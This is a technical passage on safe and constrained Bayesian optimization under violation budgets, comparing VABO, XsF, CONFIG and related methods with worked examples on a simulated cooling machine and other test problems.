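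Zhou and Ji's other example is a cloud service that may exceed its latency threshold on fewer than 5% of jobs. A signed sum of latencies does not enforce that limit, because one job that finishes 90 milliseconds early offsets nine that finish 10 milliseconds late. The sum is then zero even though 90% of jobs are late. If g(x) is instead defined as the share of late jobs at setting x minus 0.05, the signed sum keeps the average share of late jobs at or below 5%.

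A soft constraint can also change which solution is best. Zhou and Ji compare their algorithm with the best probability distribution over settings whose average constraint value is at most zero. Suppose the cooling machine uses 1,000 watts at a setting 1 K under the limit, 900 watts at a setting 1 K over, and 980 watts at the best safe setting, exactly at the limit. Alternating between the first two settings uses 950 watts on average and has a signed sum of zero. Its regret against the best safe setting averages −30 watts per trial, and every second trial violates the constraint.

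### Violations that nobody observes

All of these formulas use the true value of g, which a noisy sensor measures only approximately. Suppose the temperature readings in the ten-trial run have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 K. A trial that is really 1 K under the limit then has a 16% chance of reading above it. On average, the readings give 3.1 violations instead of 2, a cumulative violation of 4.75 K instead of 4 K, and a squared cost of 12.5 instead of 10. Only the signed sum is correct on average, because positive and negative errors cancel. An operator who scores the run from raw readings will therefore tend to overstate the harm, especially when many trials lie near the limit.

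Zhang and colleagues define two versions of the rate limit for this reason. With exact readings, the violation rate must be at most α in every run. With noisy readings no method can promise this, so they require instead that

Pr(violation rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability is over the sensor noise.

In the clinical trial of Avery and colleagues, part of the constraint is never measured. A patient who receives the new drug doesn't receive the standard treatment, so nobody can observe how much better the standard treatment would have worked. Avery and colleagues replace the missing outcome with an estimated upper bound that is wrong with a small probability ε. Some violations will therefore go undetected, so they set the target for detected violations slightly below α.

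The definition of g can also exclude some harm. On the cooling machine, a temperature spike just after a change of setting doesn't count as a violation if the temperature then settles under the limit.

### Several constraints

The compressor may have a pressure limit as well as a temperature limit. Suppose trials 9 and 10 overheat, while trials 3 and 10 exceed the pressure limit. Marco and colleagues record one failure whenever a trial breaks at least one constraint, so this run has three failures. Counting each constraint separately gives two violations of each.

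Xu and colleagues give each constraint its own cost function and budget, and require its summed cost to stay within that budget. *Replicable Constrained Bandits* (2026), a study of repeated choice under several constraints, also sums the excess separately for each constraint. Separate sums avoid adding quantities in different units, such as kelvins and bars. They also prevent a generous budget for a harmless constraint from being used for violations of a dangerous one.

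The drawback is that the permitted rates add up, so with three constraints at 1% each, up to 3% of trials may violate at least one constraint. A shared count avoids this, but it treats a trial that violates every constraint the same as one that violates a single constraint. Neither method accounts for violations that are worse in combination, as when heat weakens a part that is already under excess pressure. An operator who knows of such a combination can define it as an additional constraint with a smaller violation budget.

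### Harm from a single event

Summing violations assumes that the search can continue after a violation and that the damage can be spread over the run. Marco and colleagues accept a few broken drill bits in exchange for faster drilling, but they argue that a system such as a self-driving car, where a failure may kill someone, needs a method that allows no failures.

Totals can be misleading when one event ends the run. If the third trial destroys the compressor, the run ends with one violation and looks better than a run with twenty harmless ones. The operator can try to correct this with the cost function, for example by making any excess above 5 K cost more than the entire budget. But the methods of Xu and colleagues keep within the budget only with high probability, and the cost is added only after the compressor has failed.

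For harm of this kind, the relevant quantity is the probability that it happens at any point in the run. If each trial independently has a 1% chance of destroying the machine, the chance of losing it within 100 planned trials is about 63%.

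## How can a search stay within a fixed budget of violations?

A search with a violation budget must estimate before each trial how much of the budget the trial might use, because the operator cannot undo the damage afterward. VABO, a 2021 algorithm by Xu and colleagues, limits the total penalty for violations. Before each trial, it computes how far the trial could exceed a constraint without going over the remaining budget, and it excludes settings that are too likely to exceed it by more. XsF (failures-aware excursion search), by Marco and colleagues, limits the number of failures, regardless of their size. It adjusts the probability of safety it requires of the next trial according to how many failures and trials are left.

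### The allowance for the next trial

Let B_t be the part of the violation budget that remains before trial t, which is B minus the cost of all earlier violations. The operator chooses two numbers for each trial: the fraction λ_t of the remaining budget that the trial may use, and a small probability ε_t of exceeding that amount. VABO then runs the setting with the highest constrained expected improvement among those that satisfy

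Pr(c(max{g(x), 0}) ≤ λ_t B_t) ≥ 1 − ε_t

The Gaussian process for g supplies the probability. Since the cost never falls as the excess grows, a limit on the cost is also a limit on the excess. Let r_t be the largest excess whose cost stays within λ_t B_t. For a squared cost, r_t = √(λ_t B_t). The model's prediction for g(x) is a normal distribution, so the condition becomes

μ_g(x) + zσ_g(x) ≤ r_t, where Φ(z) = 1 − ε_t

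This is SafeOpt's strict test with z in place of β and the limit raised by r_t. It requires very little computation. With fewer than six controls, the computer can check every grid point, and with six or more it can run a gradient search from several starting points.

Suppose the operator of the cooling machine plans 20 trials with a budget of 10 squared kelvins and accepts a 10% chance of exceeding it. Spreading that risk evenly across the trials means solving (1 − ε)²⁰ = 0.9, which gives ε ≈ 0.0053 and z ≈ 2.56. Let λ be 1, so any trial may use all of the remaining budget.

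At the start, the permitted excess is √10, or about 3.16 K. The model predicts that one setting will give a temperature 1 K above the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.8 K. The upper bound is 1 + 2.56 × 0.8 = 3.05 K, so the setting passes. If the search first tries a different setting that turns out to be 2 K over the limit, that violation uses 2² = 4 units of the budget and leaves 6, so the permitted excess falls to √6, or about 2.45 K. The first setting then fails with the same forecast, because the predicted chance of staying within the permitted excess is only 96.5% and the rule requires 99.5%.

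The table shows how the rule tightens as the budget shrinks. The last column gives the highest predicted temperature, relative to the limit, that still passes when the standard deviation is 0.8 K.

| Remaining budget | Permitted excess | Highest prediction that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 K | 1.12 K above the limit |
| 6 | 2.45 K | 0.40 K above |
| 1 | 1.00 K | 1.05 K below |
| 0 | 0 K | 2.05 K below |

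In the last row, the rule becomes the strict test with β = 2.56, which is somewhat more conservative than the β = 2 that many practitioners use.

If there are several constraints, VABO multiplies the probabilities that each stays within its allowance, and the product must be at least 1 − ε_t. In this example, two constraints with probabilities of 99.7% each give a product of 99.4%, which is just below the threshold.

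The fraction λ_t can keep the search from using the whole budget early. Xu and colleagues propose

λ_t = max{λ₀, 1/(T − t + 1)}

With λ₀ = 0 and 20 trials, the first trial may use 1/20 of the budget, the second 1/19 of what remains, and the last all that is left. If every trial used its full share, each share would be 0.5, equivalent to an excess of 0.71 K. Under this schedule, the forecast of +1 K would fail until the final trial, even if no earlier trial had used any of the budget. For their cooling machine, Xu and colleagues found λ₀ made little difference and set it to 1, so a single trial could use the whole budget.

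### Which risks the rule takes

VABO's rule limits the size of a violation, not its probability, so it can accept a setting that will probably overheat slightly and reject one that will probably be safe but might overheat badly. The forecast of +1 K with a standard deviation of 0.8 K passes while the budget is full, although it has only a 10.6% chance of being safe. A setting with a forecast of −2 K and a standard deviation of 3 K has a 75% chance of being safe, but it fails because its upper bound is 5.7 K.

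The search may not choose a setting that passes the test, because constrained expected improvement multiplies the expected gain by the probability of safety. A setting that is 99% safe with an expected gain of 20 watts scores 19.8, so the setting at +1 K would need an expected gain of about 187 watts to match it. VABO rarely picks a setting that its model predicts will be unsafe. The budget mostly allows it to try promising settings whose safety is uncertain.

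The score fits poorly with one of Xu and colleagues' reasons for having a budget, which is to permit small violations when the resulting knowledge speeds up the search. It counts only the expected improvement of the next trial, and an unsafe trial contributes nothing to it. The score gives no value to information, so anything useful the search learns from a violation is a side effect. Xu and colleagues note that other scores could replace this one. A score that values information would serve their purpose better.

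The limit on size also makes it hard to jump to a separate safe region. In the earlier example of two safe regions, the model predicted a value exactly at the limit for the far region, with a standard deviation of 5 K. With z = 2.56, the upper bound is 12.8 K over the limit, so the jump needs a budget of about 164 even though the setting has a 50% chance of being safe. With a budget of 10, VABO would have to cross the gap in small steps. If every setting in the gap were 1.5 K over the limit, each trial there would use 2.25 of the budget, which would be enough for four trials.

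Xu and colleagues (2024) give a one-dimensional example in which a strict search gets stuck at a local minimum, while their method reaches the global minimum with limited violations. The calculation above suggests that reaching it this way requires a shallow or narrow gap, a large budget, or a model with a small prior standard deviation. An operator who expects a distant safe region behind a deep gap gains little from a small violation budget.

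### Why the total stays within the budget

The proof takes only a few lines. Let E_t be the event that the search has completed t trials and their total cost is at most B. If E_{t−1} has occurred, the remaining budget B_t is not negative. The rule then selects a trial whose cost is at most λ_t B_t, and therefore at most B_t, with a probability of at least 1 − ε_t. Hence

Pr(E_t given E_{t−1}) ≥ 1 − ε_t

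Multiplying these probabilities over all T trials gives

Pr(E_T) ≥ (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε_T) = 1 − δ

where the operator has chosen the ε_t to make the last equality true. In the example, 20 factors of about 0.9947 multiply to 0.9.

This argument doesn't need the norm bound or the Lipschitz constant that SafeOpt's proofs use, because it assumes that the Gaussian process's probabilities are correct. VABO's guarantee therefore holds on average over functions drawn from the model, unlike SafeOpt's, and doesn't cover an individual machine that the model describes badly.

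The formula gives little protection if the model's standard deviations are too small. Suppose all 20 trials only just pass the test, and the true standard deviation is always twice the model's. Each trial then has a 10% chance of exceeding its allowance instead of 0.5%. With λ = 1, the chance of exceeding the budget at some point rises from 10% to about 88%. Most trials would pass more comfortably than that, so the risk would usually be lower.

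The proof also assumes that at least one setting passes the test at every step. This is always true in a fixed environment with exact sensors, because the model has no uncertainty at the seed and the search can repeat it without using any of the budget. With noisy sensors, it is not guaranteed. For example, if the prior standard deviation is 5 K and the sensor noise is 1 K, one reading at the seed leaves a standard deviation of about 0.98 K. Once the budget is empty, the seed passes only if its predicted temperature is at least 2.5 K below the limit. If no setting passes, the published algorithm does not specify what to do next. An operator could stop the search or return to a setting that has worked before, but the theorem covers neither choice.

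Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem covers only the total violation cost. It doesn't limit how far a rare trial can exceed the budget, and VABO stops only after such a trial has happened. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the search will find the best safe setting, or find it sooner than a strict method would. The evidence for faster progress comes from experiments.

### Results on the simulated cooling machine

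Xu and colleagues tested VABO with budgets of 0, 10 and 20 on the simulated machine with the 331 K limit, and compared it with a strict search and ordinary constrained expected improvement. With a budget of 10, the best safe setting after 20 steps used about 9% less power than the best initial safe setting. The power fell slightly faster than with constrained expected improvement and much faster than with the strict search.

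VABO stayed within its budget, while the ordinary search used more than ten times a budget of 10. Because each violation is squared before it counts against the budget, a single trial about 10 K over the limit would be enough to cause that overrun. Most of the ordinary search's total came in the last few steps. The discharge temperature is sensitive to the position of the expansion valve, which has to be adjusted together with the fan speeds. After step 12, the ordinary search made large changes to the valve while keeping the indoor fan slow, and its score did not penalize the resulting overheating in proportion to its size.

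Doubling the budget from 10 to 20 helped little. Even with a budget of 0, VABO found better settings faster than the strict search did. Both methods were set to avoid every violation, so tolerance for violations cannot explain the difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the strict search was slower because some of its trials only enlarged its certified set.

Part of VABO's improvement over the strict search therefore came from a better rule for choosing among permitted settings, which an operator could adopt without tolerating any violations. Comparing VABO at budgets of 10 and 0 would show what tolerance adds. Xu and colleagues plot both runs but state the percentage saving only for the budget of 10. They also report no averages over repeated runs, so chance could account for some of the differences.

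The machine was a detailed simulation based on a real prototype. Xu and colleagues validated its behavior against the real system but caution that its numerical values do not represent any product. The 9% saving is relative to a starting point that had never been optimized, and a skilled engineer might have achieved part of it by hand.

### Changing weather

A setting that is safe on a cool morning may overheat the compressor on a hot afternoon. In 2024, Xu and colleagues extended VABO to handle changing weather and called the new method VACBO. Its models for power and temperature take the ambient temperature and humidity as additional inputs. VACBO measures the weather before each trial and then chooses the three settings it controls.

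Expected improvement compares each candidate with the lowest power measured so far, so a very low reading from a cool day would make every setting look poor on a hot one. VACBO instead uses the lowest power that the model predicts for the current weather. However, this minimum covers the whole search range, including settings predicted to overheat. If the model predicts 850 watts at an unsafe setting and 900 watts at the best safe one, the safe setting has almost no expected improvement when its power is well known. The score may then favor safe settings whose power is less certain, even if they use more power.

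VACBO also releases its budget gradually and caps the cost of each trial. The allowance for trial t is

A_t = min{max{B·S_t − cost so far, 0}, C}

where S_t is the released share of the budget, which never falls and reaches 1 at the last trial, and C is the largest cost the operator accepts for a single trial. Take a budget of 10, 20 trials and a cap of 4, and let S_t rise in a straight line as 0.2 + 0.8t/20. At trial 5 the search has released 40% of the budget. If it has used none, the allowance is 4 and the permitted excess is 2 K. By trial 10 the released amount is 6, but the cap keeps the allowance at 4. If trial 10 then turns out to be 2 K over the limit, the allowance at trial 11 is 6.4 − 4 = 2.4, which permits an excess of 1.55 K.

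With this rule, the same chain of probabilities shows that both the total and the cap hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The requirement that some setting passes is harder to meet than in the original version. The seed was safe in the weather the operator tested it in, but the model may be too uncertain to approve it in new weather. After exceeding its budget, the extended algorithm continues with an allowance of zero, whereas the original stops.

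Xu and colleagues tested VACBO on the same simulator with a limit of 333 K, wider ranges for the controls and a new setting every three minutes. In the first test, the weather repeated a list of conditions with some random variation. VACBO used about 12.2% less power on average than fixed settings, and its violations were small and brief. The strict search saved very little power, and the ordinary constrained search at one point exceeded the limit by more than 150 K. In the second test, which used weather recorded in Zurich on a July afternoon in 2019, VACBO stayed within 0.5 K of the limit, while the ordinary search exceeded it by at least 2 K.

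VACBO needed 11.5 seconds of computation per step, compared with 28.7 for the strict search and 97.3 for the ordinary one. All three fit into the three minutes between settings. The ambient temperature varied by only 1 to 2 K in both tests, so they do not show how the method would perform when the season changes.

These experiments relied less on the theorem than the formulas suggest. Xu and colleagues used a constant ε of 0.01 because the values from the proof were conservative. Trying a new setting every three minutes for five hours gives 100 trials, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so the proof would guarantee only a 37% chance of staying within the budget. They also fixed the variance of the temperature model at 2. If that figure is in squared kelvins, the prior standard deviation is 1.4 K, and an excess of 150 K would be more than 100 standard deviations away. A model that gives such an excess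 almost no probability cannot have correct probabilities over the whole search range. VACBO may have done well because it stayed close to settings it had already tried, where the model was more accurate.

### A threshold that reacts to failures

VABO's rule is less useful when the operator counts failures, such as unstable controllers for a cart with a pole. If each violation counts as 1, whatever its size, the allowance permits either a violation of any size or none at all. With λ = 1 and a budget of 10, VABO would behave like ordinary constrained search until the tenth failure and like a strict search afterward. The schedule that divides the budget evenly wouldn't help much. In a run of 20 trials, it would make the first ten strict and leave the last ten unrestricted.

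XsF instead changes its caution gradually. It keeps a required probability of safety p_t, which Marco and colleagues start at 10%. The probability moves between a cautious target of 99% and a risky target of 1%. To keep it between 0 and 1, the method works with s_t = Φ⁻¹(p_t), the point on the normal curve that has probability p_t below it. The targets are then 2.33 and −2.33, and the starting value is −1.28. After each trial, XsF applies the control law

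s_{t+1} = s_t + (2.33 − s_t)·F_t/b_t + (−2.33 − s_t)·b_t/(2n_t)

F_t is 1 if the trial failed and 0 otherwise, b_t is the number of failures left in the budget, and n_t is the number of trials left. The middle term acts only after a failure and moves s_t toward the cautious target, with a larger step when fewer failures are left. The last term acts after every trial and moves s_t toward the risky target, with a larger step when many failures remain relative to the number of trials left.

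Suppose a failure leaves a budget of 9 more failures for the remaining 90 trials, and the required probability is still 10%. The middle term is 3.61/9 = 0.40 and the last term is −1.04 × 9/180 = −0.05, so s_t rises from −1.28 to −0.93 and the required probability rises from 10% to 17.5%. If the failure had left a budget of only 1 more for the 90 trials, the middle term would be 3.61, the last term would be nearly zero, and the required probability would jump from 10% to just under 99%.

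The change from 10% to 17.5% has no immediate effect, because XsF enforces the required probability only when it exceeds 50%. In the example with 9 failures left, three more failures in a row would raise the requirement to 28%, 40% and 55%. XsF would start enforcing it only after the search's fourth failure, and two safe trials would then bring it back under 50%. With 1 failure left, that would take 67 safe trials in a row, leaving only 23 trials.

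Unused failures have no value after the last trial, so it makes sense for the search to take more risk when it has failures to spare. If it has more allowed failures left than trials, the budget can no longer run out, and XsF sets the required probability to its minimum of 1%.

When no failures are left in the budget, XsF requires every remaining trial to have at least a 99% chance of safety according to the model. If 50 trials remain and each only just meets this requirement, the chance of at least one more failure is about 40%. Marco and colleagues describe going over the budget as strictly forbidden, but their algorithm doesn't prevent it, and they don't prove a limit on how often it happens. The calculation behind VABO suggests requiring about a 99.8% chance of safety for each of the 50 trials, which would keep the total risk at 10% if the model is right.

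### What the tests of XsF measured

XsF has its own score for choosing among settings, which rests on the idea of a level crossing. Imagine that the search knew the minimum of f. A level slightly above that minimum would cross the graph of f only near the best setting, so a place where f probably crosses the level is a good place to look. The score for a level u with a single control is

score(x) = (probability density of f(x) at u) × (expected steepness of f at x, given f(x) = u)

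The minimum is unknown, so the search draws several plausible values for it from a distribution that lies below the best reading so far, and averages the resulting scores. Early in a run these values are spread out, and the search explores. Later they cluster just below the best reading, and the search concentrates on promising settings.

Marco and colleagues compared XsF with constrained expected improvement and with predictive entropy search, which picks the trials that should reveal most about the location of the optimum. Each method had 100 planned trials and a fixed failure budget, and the comparison methods stopped when they used up that budget. The table gives the average regret over 50 runs, with the number of safe trials in brackets. They measured regret against the lowest value of f anywhere, safe or not, or, for the random functions, against an assumed lower bound.

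| Test problem | Failure budget | Constrained expected improvement | Predictive entropy search | XsF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman function, 6 controls | 10 | 0.33 (68) | 0.14 (61) | 0.09 (90) |
| Michalewicz function, 10 controls | 10 | 0.75 (15) | 0.74 (16) | 0.70 (28) |
| Random functions, 3 controls | 15 | 0.71 (21) | 1.32 (14) | 0.30 (52) |

XsF had the lowest average regret and the most safe trials on all three problems. Its advantage over predictive entropy search on the Hartman function is small compared with the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.22), so it could be due to chance. Its advantage on the random functions is much clearer.

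The counts of safe trials also show how well the control law made the budget last. On the Hartman function, 90 safe trials and a budget of 10 failures are consistent with a run that used all 100 trials. On the Michalewicz function, XsF made only 28 safe trials. Completing all 100 would have meant 72 failures, far more than the 10 allowed, so the runs probably ended after about 38 trials. The control law made the budget last longer than the other methods did, but not nearly long enough for the planned 100 trials. Estimating the safe settings for ten controls from a few dozen trials is hard, and requiring 99% safety gives little protection if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

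The cause of the lower regret is also uncertain because, as with VABO, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of managing the budget. Marco and colleagues also tested their score on problems without constraints, where the failure budget has no effect. It reached an average regret of 0.02 on the Hartman function, while the best of the four standard methods reached 0.34. On random functions the figures were 0.19 and 0.86. The score alone gives a large advantage on these problems. A fair test of the control law would combine it with constrained expected improvement, or use the new score with a constant safety threshold, but Marco and colleagues report neither.

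Two further tests came closer to practical use. In one, XsF searched for a compressed neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. It adjusted three numbers to minimize the error while keeping the network's size below 15 kilobytes. It had 20 trials of about 25 minutes each, of which 5 were allowed to fail. The best network had an error of 0.76% and a size of 12.4 kilobytes. XsF achieved the lowest regret over five repetitions, though an oversized network in this test wasted only computing time.

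In the other test, XsF had 100 trials and 15 permitted failures to tune four gains of a simulated controller that balances a pole on a cart. A controller failed if the cart moved past the end of its rail. Over ten repetitions, XsF found better controllers than the two other methods did. None of these experiments used a physical machine.

### A climbing robot and later work

Yu, Cao and Rosendo (2022), in *Learning to Climb*, applied excursion search to a real legged robot that had to climb obstacles of different heights, which require different movements. Their algorithm, CoCoBo, models the reward and the constraints as functions of the movement and the current situation, much as VACBO includes the weather. During 50 training steps, the robot learned to climb an obstacle taller than itself.

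CoCoBo completed more trials than the methods Yu and colleagues compared it with, and its regret was lower or equal in each situation. On artificial test functions, it had the lowest average regret in all but one case, where every method did poorly. The robot test matters because a real robot's fall has consequences that a simulator can miss. The test also suits a failure budget, since the robot can usually try again after a failed climb.

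Few later papers build directly on this approach. In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues place limited failure budgets between safe and constrained optimization, and give XsF, the 2022 conference version of VABO and the climbing robot as examples. They cite nothing newer in this category. Recent papers on neighboring problems mostly use other kinds of limit. For example, *What price to pay?* (2025) tunes a building's controller with an algorithm that bounds the cumulative violation but doesn't hold it to a budget set in advance.

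*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) sets a budget for the average violation instead of the total. Its algorithm repeatedly chooses among ready-made controllers according to the situation. In one test, the budget limits the average overshoot, which is about 0.44 cm when always choosing the controller with the least overshoot and about 2.0 cm when ignoring the constraint. In another test, which limits thermal discomfort, the runs ended within 2% of their budgets after 20,000 rounds. That is far more trials than an operator can run on a machine that takes minutes or hours for each one.

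In the overshoot test, shrinking the budget from 2 cm to 0.5 cm increases the lowest achievable loss by a factor of about 2.5, from 0.116 to 0.292.

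## How fast do violations add up without a fixed budget?

An operator must set a violation budget in advance, but may have no basis for choosing 10 squared kelvins over 100. Some methods don't need a budget. Instead, they have proven bounds on how fast the total violation can grow with the number of trials, T. If the total grows more slowly than T, the average violation per trial tends to zero, although the total may keep rising forever.

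### Trying any setting that might be safe

SafeOpt tries a setting only if the upper confidence bound on g is at or below zero. CONFIG, the algorithm that Xu and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-box Functions*, uses the lower bound instead. It runs the setting with the lowest value of μ_f(x) − βσ_f(x) among those that satisfy

l_g(x) = μ_g(x) − βσ_g(x) ≤ 0

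With β = 2, this test admits every setting with at least a 2.3% chance of being safe, whereas the strict test requires at least 97.7%. The method is called optimistic because it assumes the best plausible values of both power and temperature.

An optimistic search doesn't need a known safe setting to start from. If the prior mean of g is zero, every untested setting passes, so the search can jump to the far safe region of machine P or, just as easily, to an overheating setting on machine Q.

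The search limits its violations by learning from them. Suppose the model predicts that a setting of the cooling machine will run 1 K over the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.8 K. The lower bound is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 K, so the search still allows the setting. The operator tries it and measures an excess of exactly 1 K with a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 K. The model's standard deviation there falls to about 0.19 K and the lower bound rises to about +0.6 K, so the search excludes that setting and others close to it from then on.

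### From one interval to the total

The bound on the total starts from a single trial. If the confidence bounds hold, the violation at x_t satisfies

g(x_t) ≤ μ_g(x_t) + βσ_g(x_t) = l_g(x_t) + 2βσ_g(x_t) ≤ 2βσ_g(x_t)

The last step holds because the search only tries settings with l_g(x_t) ≤ 0, so a violation can be no larger than the width of the confidence interval for g. The best safe setting x* always satisfies l_g(x*) ≤ 0, so the search chooses another setting only if that setting's lower confidence bound on f is no higher than that of x*. The regret at trial t is therefore at most the width of the confidence interval for f, which is 2βσ_f(x_t).

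Large violations require wide intervals, and each trial narrows the interval where it takes place. Information theory gives a way to add up this effect. If the noise has standard deviation τ, a reading at x_t carries

½ ln(1 + σ_g²(x_t)/τ²)

nats of information about g, where σ_g(x_t) is the model's standard deviation before the reading and a nat is a unit equal to about 1.44 bits. The information in a whole run is the sum of these terms. The maximum information gain γ is the largest sum that any choice of T trials could produce.

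With a prior standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, one reading gives 2.3 nats of information. A hundred readings at the same setting give only 4.6 nats, because each later reading adds little to the earlier ones, while a hundred at unrelated settings would give 231. For smooth functions, the total is much closer to 4.6 than to 231, since a reading at one setting also gives information about the values nearby. For the squared-exponential kernel with d controls, γ, the maximum information from T readings, grows no faster than (ln T)^(d+1), up to a constant.

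If the prior standard deviation is at most 1, the squared standard deviations at the T trials sum to at most 2γ/ln(1 + 1/τ²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts this into a limit on their plain sum, which is at most the square root of T times the sum of squares. Multiplying by 2β gives

cumulative violation ≤ 2β √(2Tγ / ln(1 + 1/τ²))

Xu and colleagues obtain 4β√((T + 2)γ) by nearly the same route. Apart from β, both expressions grow as √(Tγ).

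The factor β also grows with T. If g is a fixed function with a known norm bound, a valid β contains a term that grows as √γ, so the bound on total violation grows as γ√T. This is still slower than T for the squared-exponential kernel, but may not be for kernels that allow rougher functions. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν, γ grows roughly as T^(d/(2ν+d)). With three controls and ν = 1.5, γ grows as √T and the bound grows in proportion to T, so it no longer implies that the average violation vanishes. With ν = 2.5, the bound grows as T^(7/8), only slightly slower than T.

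### A shrinking average and a rising total

Suppose the cumulative violation on the cooling machine is 2√T kelvins:

| Trials | Cumulative violation | Average per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.9 K | 0.45 K |
| 100 | 20 K | 0.20 K |
| 1,000 | 63 K | 0.063 K |
| 10,000 | 200 K | 0.020 K |

Halving the average violation takes four times as many trials and doubles the total. An operator who cares about the average condition of the machine over a long service life may find this acceptable. If every excess kelvin permanently breaks down some oil, the total in the middle column matters more, and it keeps growing without limit.

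The total violation keeps rising because small violations are hard to detect. With β = 2 and sensor noise τ = 0.2 K, the search rules out a setting 0.1 K over the limit only when the model's standard deviation there falls below 0.05 K. That takes about 16 readings and adds 1.6 K to the total. A setting 0.04 K over the limit takes about 100 readings to rule out and adds 4 K. In general, the excess that adds the most violation over T trials is about βτ/√T, which is just small enough to go undetected until the end, and the resulting total is about βτ√T.

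No method can avoid this growth entirely while keeping regret low on every machine. Suppose a setting saves 100 watts compared with every alternative, and its temperature is either 0.05 K above the limit or 0.05 K below it. The sensor noise is 1 K, so 100 readings leave a standard error of 0.1 K. If the setting is safe, a search with low regret must use it often, say in 90 of 100 trials on average. By Pinsker's inequality, the same search must use it in at least 40 trials on average if the setting is unsafe, for a cumulative violation of at least 2 K. Repeating the argument for T trials and sensor noise τ, with an excess of τ/(2√T), gives a minimum cumulative violation of 0.2τ√T, or 20 K for 10,000 trials. The argument assumes that the search cannot get nearly the same saving at a slightly cooler setting. If it can, a small safety margin uses little extra power and prevents most of these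 violations.

A slowly growing total also comes with a guarantee about the best setting found. Since the average interval width shrinks, at least one trial must have narrow intervals for both f and g. Xu and colleagues prove that some trial comes within an error of order γ/√T of the optimal power and exceeds the limit by at most an amount of the same order. That setting may still be slightly unsafe, so an operator who needs the final setting to be safe should choose one that also passes the strict test.

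### Declaring that no safe setting exists

On a hot day, every setting of the cooling machine might exceed 331 K. A strict search has no procedure for this case because it needs a safe seed. An optimistic search stops and declares the problem infeasible when the lower bound on g is above zero everywhere, since no safe setting can then exist if the confidence bounds hold. A false alarm can occur only if the bounds fail, which has a probability of at most δ under the theorem's assumptions. Standard deviations that are too small make false alarms more likely.

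The bound on violations also implies that the search must eventually declare the problem infeasible if no setting meets the limit. Suppose the coolest setting is e kelvins over the limit. Every trial before the declaration then violates the constraint by at least e, so the total violation after T trials is at least eT. Because the bound grows more slowly than T, eT would eventually exceed it, so the search must stop before then.

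The guaranteed time to declare the problem infeasible can be very long. In the one-control example, one unit is 5 K and the lengthscale is 0.1. If the coolest setting is 2 K over the limit, β = 2 and the noise is 0.5 K, the formula allows more than 1,000 trials before that declaration. In practice, about a dozen evenly spaced readings would usually be enough, because they leave little uncertainty anywhere between 0 and 1. Even those dozen trials would add at least 24 K of violation, since each is at least 2 K over the limit.

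With several constraints, a test that checks each one separately can miss conflicts between them. *CONFIG* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which applies the method to control systems, checks the lowest value of each constraint's lower bound separately. Suppose the temperature limit requires a valve position above 260 counts and the pressure limit requires one below 240. Each constraint can be satisfied alone, so the separate checks don't detect that no setting satisfies both. *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether any single setting could satisfy all the constraints together, which detects this conflict.

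### Four optimistic methods

Later papers apply the optimistic test to different kinds of measurement. The table uses this report's sign convention and its β, the number of standard deviations in the confidence bounds.

| Method | Assumption about the unknown functions | Problem it handles | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONFIG | Fixed, with a known norm bound | One objective, all functions measured at each trial | Violation ≤ 4β√((T + 2)γ) |
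| CUQB | Random draws from a Gaussian process, passed through known formulas | Systems with partly known equations | Regret and violation grow more slowly than T under smoothness conditions |
| UCB-D | Random draws, finite list of settings | One function measured at each trial | Regret or violation, whichever is larger, sums to at most β√(8nTγ/ln(1 + 1/τ²)) for n functions |
| COMBOO | Random draws | Several objectives | Violation ≤ 4β√((T + 2)γ) + π²/3 |

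The assumption in the second column affects the growth rate through β. If the functions are random draws from the model and the list of settings is finite, β grows only as the square root of a logarithm. With 100 settings, one objective, one constraint and δ = 0.05, β is about 6 at trial 100. The total violation then grows at roughly √(Tγ) instead of γ√T. For the Matérn kernel with three controls and ν = 1.5, that means T^(3/4) instead of T. However, the guarantee holds only on average over functions drawn from the model, as VABO's does.

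*No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (Lu and Paulson, 2023) presents CUQB, a method that uses equations engineers already have. The Gaussian process models only the unknown outputs, and known formulas turn these into the objective and the constraints. Suppose, for example, that a formula squares an error h, which the model predicts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square can't be negative, and it has a 95% chance of exceeding 0.004. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance as h² would put that bound at −1.3. CUQB instead estimates the bound by drawing samples of h, applying the formula and sorting the results. This gives more realistic bounds when the equations are right, but an error in the known formula would make them less reliable.

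UCB-D, from *Optimistic Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (Nguyen, Chew and colleagues, 2024), is for cases where the operator can measure f and g separately. It chooses a setting by the optimistic rule, then decides which function to measure there by comparing the largest plausible violation, u_g(x_t), with the width of the interval for f, 2βσ_f(x_t). It measures the constraint if the violation is larger and the objective otherwise. The violation is in kelvins and the width is in watts, so the operator has to scale the two functions sensibly. Measuring them separately saves effort when each needs its own simulation or laboratory assay. It would not protect the compressor, which overheats at an unsafe setting even if the operator doesn't measure its temperature.

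COMBOO handles objectives that conflict, such as low power and low noise. Li and colleagues measure progress by the volume of outcomes that at least one of the safe settings found so far can match or beat. Each trial combines the optimistic estimates of the objectives with randomly drawn weights, so the search explores different compromises over a run. COMBOO's bound on violations has almost the same form as CONFIG's because both methods test g in the same way.

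### CONFIG in simulation

Xu and colleagues tested CONFIG on a function of two controls, each between −10 and 10:

f(x) = cos(2x₁) cos(x₂) + sin(x₁), with g(x) = cos(x₁ + x₂) + 0.6

The safe settings cover about 29% of the square and form six separate diagonal bands. Each method ran for 30 steps from each of 30 random safe starting points. CONFIG found the global optimum within 20 steps from every starting point. SafeOpt sometimes got stuck at a local minimum, and constrained expected improvement sometimes did not come close to the optimum.

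In the second test, the methods adjusted the feed rate and temperature of a simulated chemical reactor to maximize profit, with limits on two substances in the output. CONFIG and constrained expected improvement both reached a negligible error within 20 steps, averaged over 30 random starting points. The test left out SafeOpt because it needs a known safe setting to start from, and none was available.

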